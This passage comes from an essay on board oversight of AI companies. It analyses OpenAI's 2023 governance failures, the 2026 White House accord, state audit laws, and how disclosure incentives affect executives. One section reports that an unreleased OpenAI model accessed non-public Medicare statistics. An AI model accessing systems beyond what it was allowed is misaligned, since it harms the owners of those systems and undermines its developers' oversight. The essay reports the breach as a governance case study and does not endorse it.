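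Directors do receive the results under the White House accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Each company agreed to work with an independent outside auditor and to designate an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the auditor and internal teams and makes sure the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

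If OpenAI had had such a committee in December 2022, an auditor might have told it about India without waiting for a director to ask. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, so a company can drop the audit that goes to its board. The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a company's safeguards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Illinois can compel an audit, but the findings need not reach the board, so directors could require the Illinois auditor to brief them in person.

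Annual audits are also slow. In an essay that September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who was there every week might have heard about the release in India within days. How much this helps directors depends on whether the evaluators can speak to them without an executive's permission. If the evaluators report only to management, an executive can summarise their findings for the board, as Altman summarised the panel's. Executives could also show the evaluators the final test results but not the messages in which staff disagreed about those results.

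### An outside inquiry before dismissal

By November 2023 the directors already knew that the panel had approved only one feature and that Altman owned the Startup Fund. They did not know whether Altman had realised his statements were wrong, or how much of Sutskever's second-hand evidence was true. An outside lawyer could, perhaps in a few days, have asked Kwon about the legal advice, Lightcap about Y Combinator and the panel about GPT-4 Turbo. The lawyer could also have asked each director separately what Altman had said about Toner. These interviews would have answered most of the questions that embarrassed Sutskever at his deposition.

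Altman might well have found out about an inquiry. Under the 2016 bylaws, the board could not have met to authorise one without giving him and Brockman 48 hours' notice, and most of the witnesses worked for him. The independent directors could have informally asked a lawyer to make a few calls, but the lawyer would have had no authority to search the company's messages. WilmerHale had that access and took three months, and an inquiry that long would have been unlikely to stay secret.

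Boards could avoid this problem by making such checks routine. If a law firm had already been verifying some of management's claims every quarter, a question to Kwon about legal advice would not have alarmed anyone. The firm would also have counted the statements that turned out to be right, which nobody did at OpenAI.

Random checks would be a weak version of this. If 2% of an executive's statements are seriously wrong, 20 checks have only a 33% chance of finding any of them. The firm would do better to check whenever an executive says that someone has approved a release. An executive could respond by making such claims less often or more vaguely, but a director can ask about a vague claim.

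| Incident | Panel records sent to directors | Staff answerable to the board | Employee reports under SB 53 | Annual safety audit | Outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Only if the panel reviewed it | Probably | No | No | Directors already knew; could ask why Altman was silent |
| Startup Fund | No | Probably, with a register of interests | No | No | Could establish who profited |
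| Approval of GPT-4 features | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Perhaps, months later | Could ask what Altman knew |
| Release in India | Only with a full list of releases | Probably | If it broke a published framework | If it broke a published framework | Could ask whether Altman knew |
| Legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo | Would show whether the panel reviewed it | Perhaps | Only a skipped review | Only a skipped review | Yes |
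| Views on Toner's seat | No | No | No | No | Probably |

The table is based on the assumption that the legal checks applied to OpenAI at the time. Staff who reported to the board seem like the best single remedy, because they could have looked into matters unrelated to safety. But sending the panel's records to the directors would have taken almost no effort and would have caught the clearest false statement.

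### The Medicare disclosure

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company says the model did not access personal health records.

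Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Neither report gives the date OpenAI's directors learned of the breach.

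The date the directors found out matters a good deal for judging how well the company keeps its present board informed. If they knew in August, they could have asked why nobody had told Australia. If they found out only in September, the company had delayed telling them too.

By OpenAI's account, nobody at the company knew about the breach between 18 June and August, so even a candid executive could not have reported it. Better monitoring might have helped, and Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. After learning of the breach, the company took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Kwon's reasons for the delay may be honest, but an executive could withhold bad news from a board for weeks for the same reasons. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

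The new state laws would probably not have shortened the delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the engrossed Illinois bill gives them 72 hours. But both define such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the reports go to state officials. The White House accord fits this case better because it covers models that access technical systems in unintended ways. But the companies signed it after OpenAI had told Australia, and the terms quoted in press reports include no deadline for telling the board.

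A board could set its own deadline. For example, staff who discover that a model has entered someone else's system could have 48 hours to tell the chair of the safety committee, even if they don't yet understand what happened. OpenAI can apparently work this fast, since Kwon said that after a later hack it had alerted the government of New South Wales within 48 hours.

### Whether executives would volunteer less

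All these checks might make executives less forthcoming. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a strict board less because he expects it to overrule him. A board that reads the panel's records and employs its own investigators is stricter than the one OpenAI had in 2022.

But in the model, a check can also have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the executive kept quiet because a strict board had a 50% chance of overruling him if he shared his plan, an expected loss of 5, and its advice was worth only 3. Now suppose the board's checks would uncover 80% of what he hides. If he keeps quiet, he still has a 40% chance of being overruled. Sharing raises that by only 10 percentage points, an added expected loss of 1, so he is better off telling the directors and getting their advice.

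With these numbers, he shares information whenever the checks would find more than 40% of what he hides. The objection is therefore strongest when a board becomes more suspicious without becoming better informed. It is a weak objection to sending the panel's decisions to the directors, because an executive gains little by hiding something they will read anyway. A standing rule is also less insulting than a special request, since it applies to every executive and doesn't suggest that anyone has lied.

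The objection is more serious for things that no check can find, such as an executive's early plans or private doubts, because directors would no longer learn of them if he stopped sharing them. OpenAI's directors had less to lose than most, since by Toner's account they already heard little.

Executives and staff might also respond by writing less down. A board can limit this by requiring a written approval for every release, including releases by partners such as Microsoft. If an approval is missing, the directors can ask why without first proving that anyone hid it.
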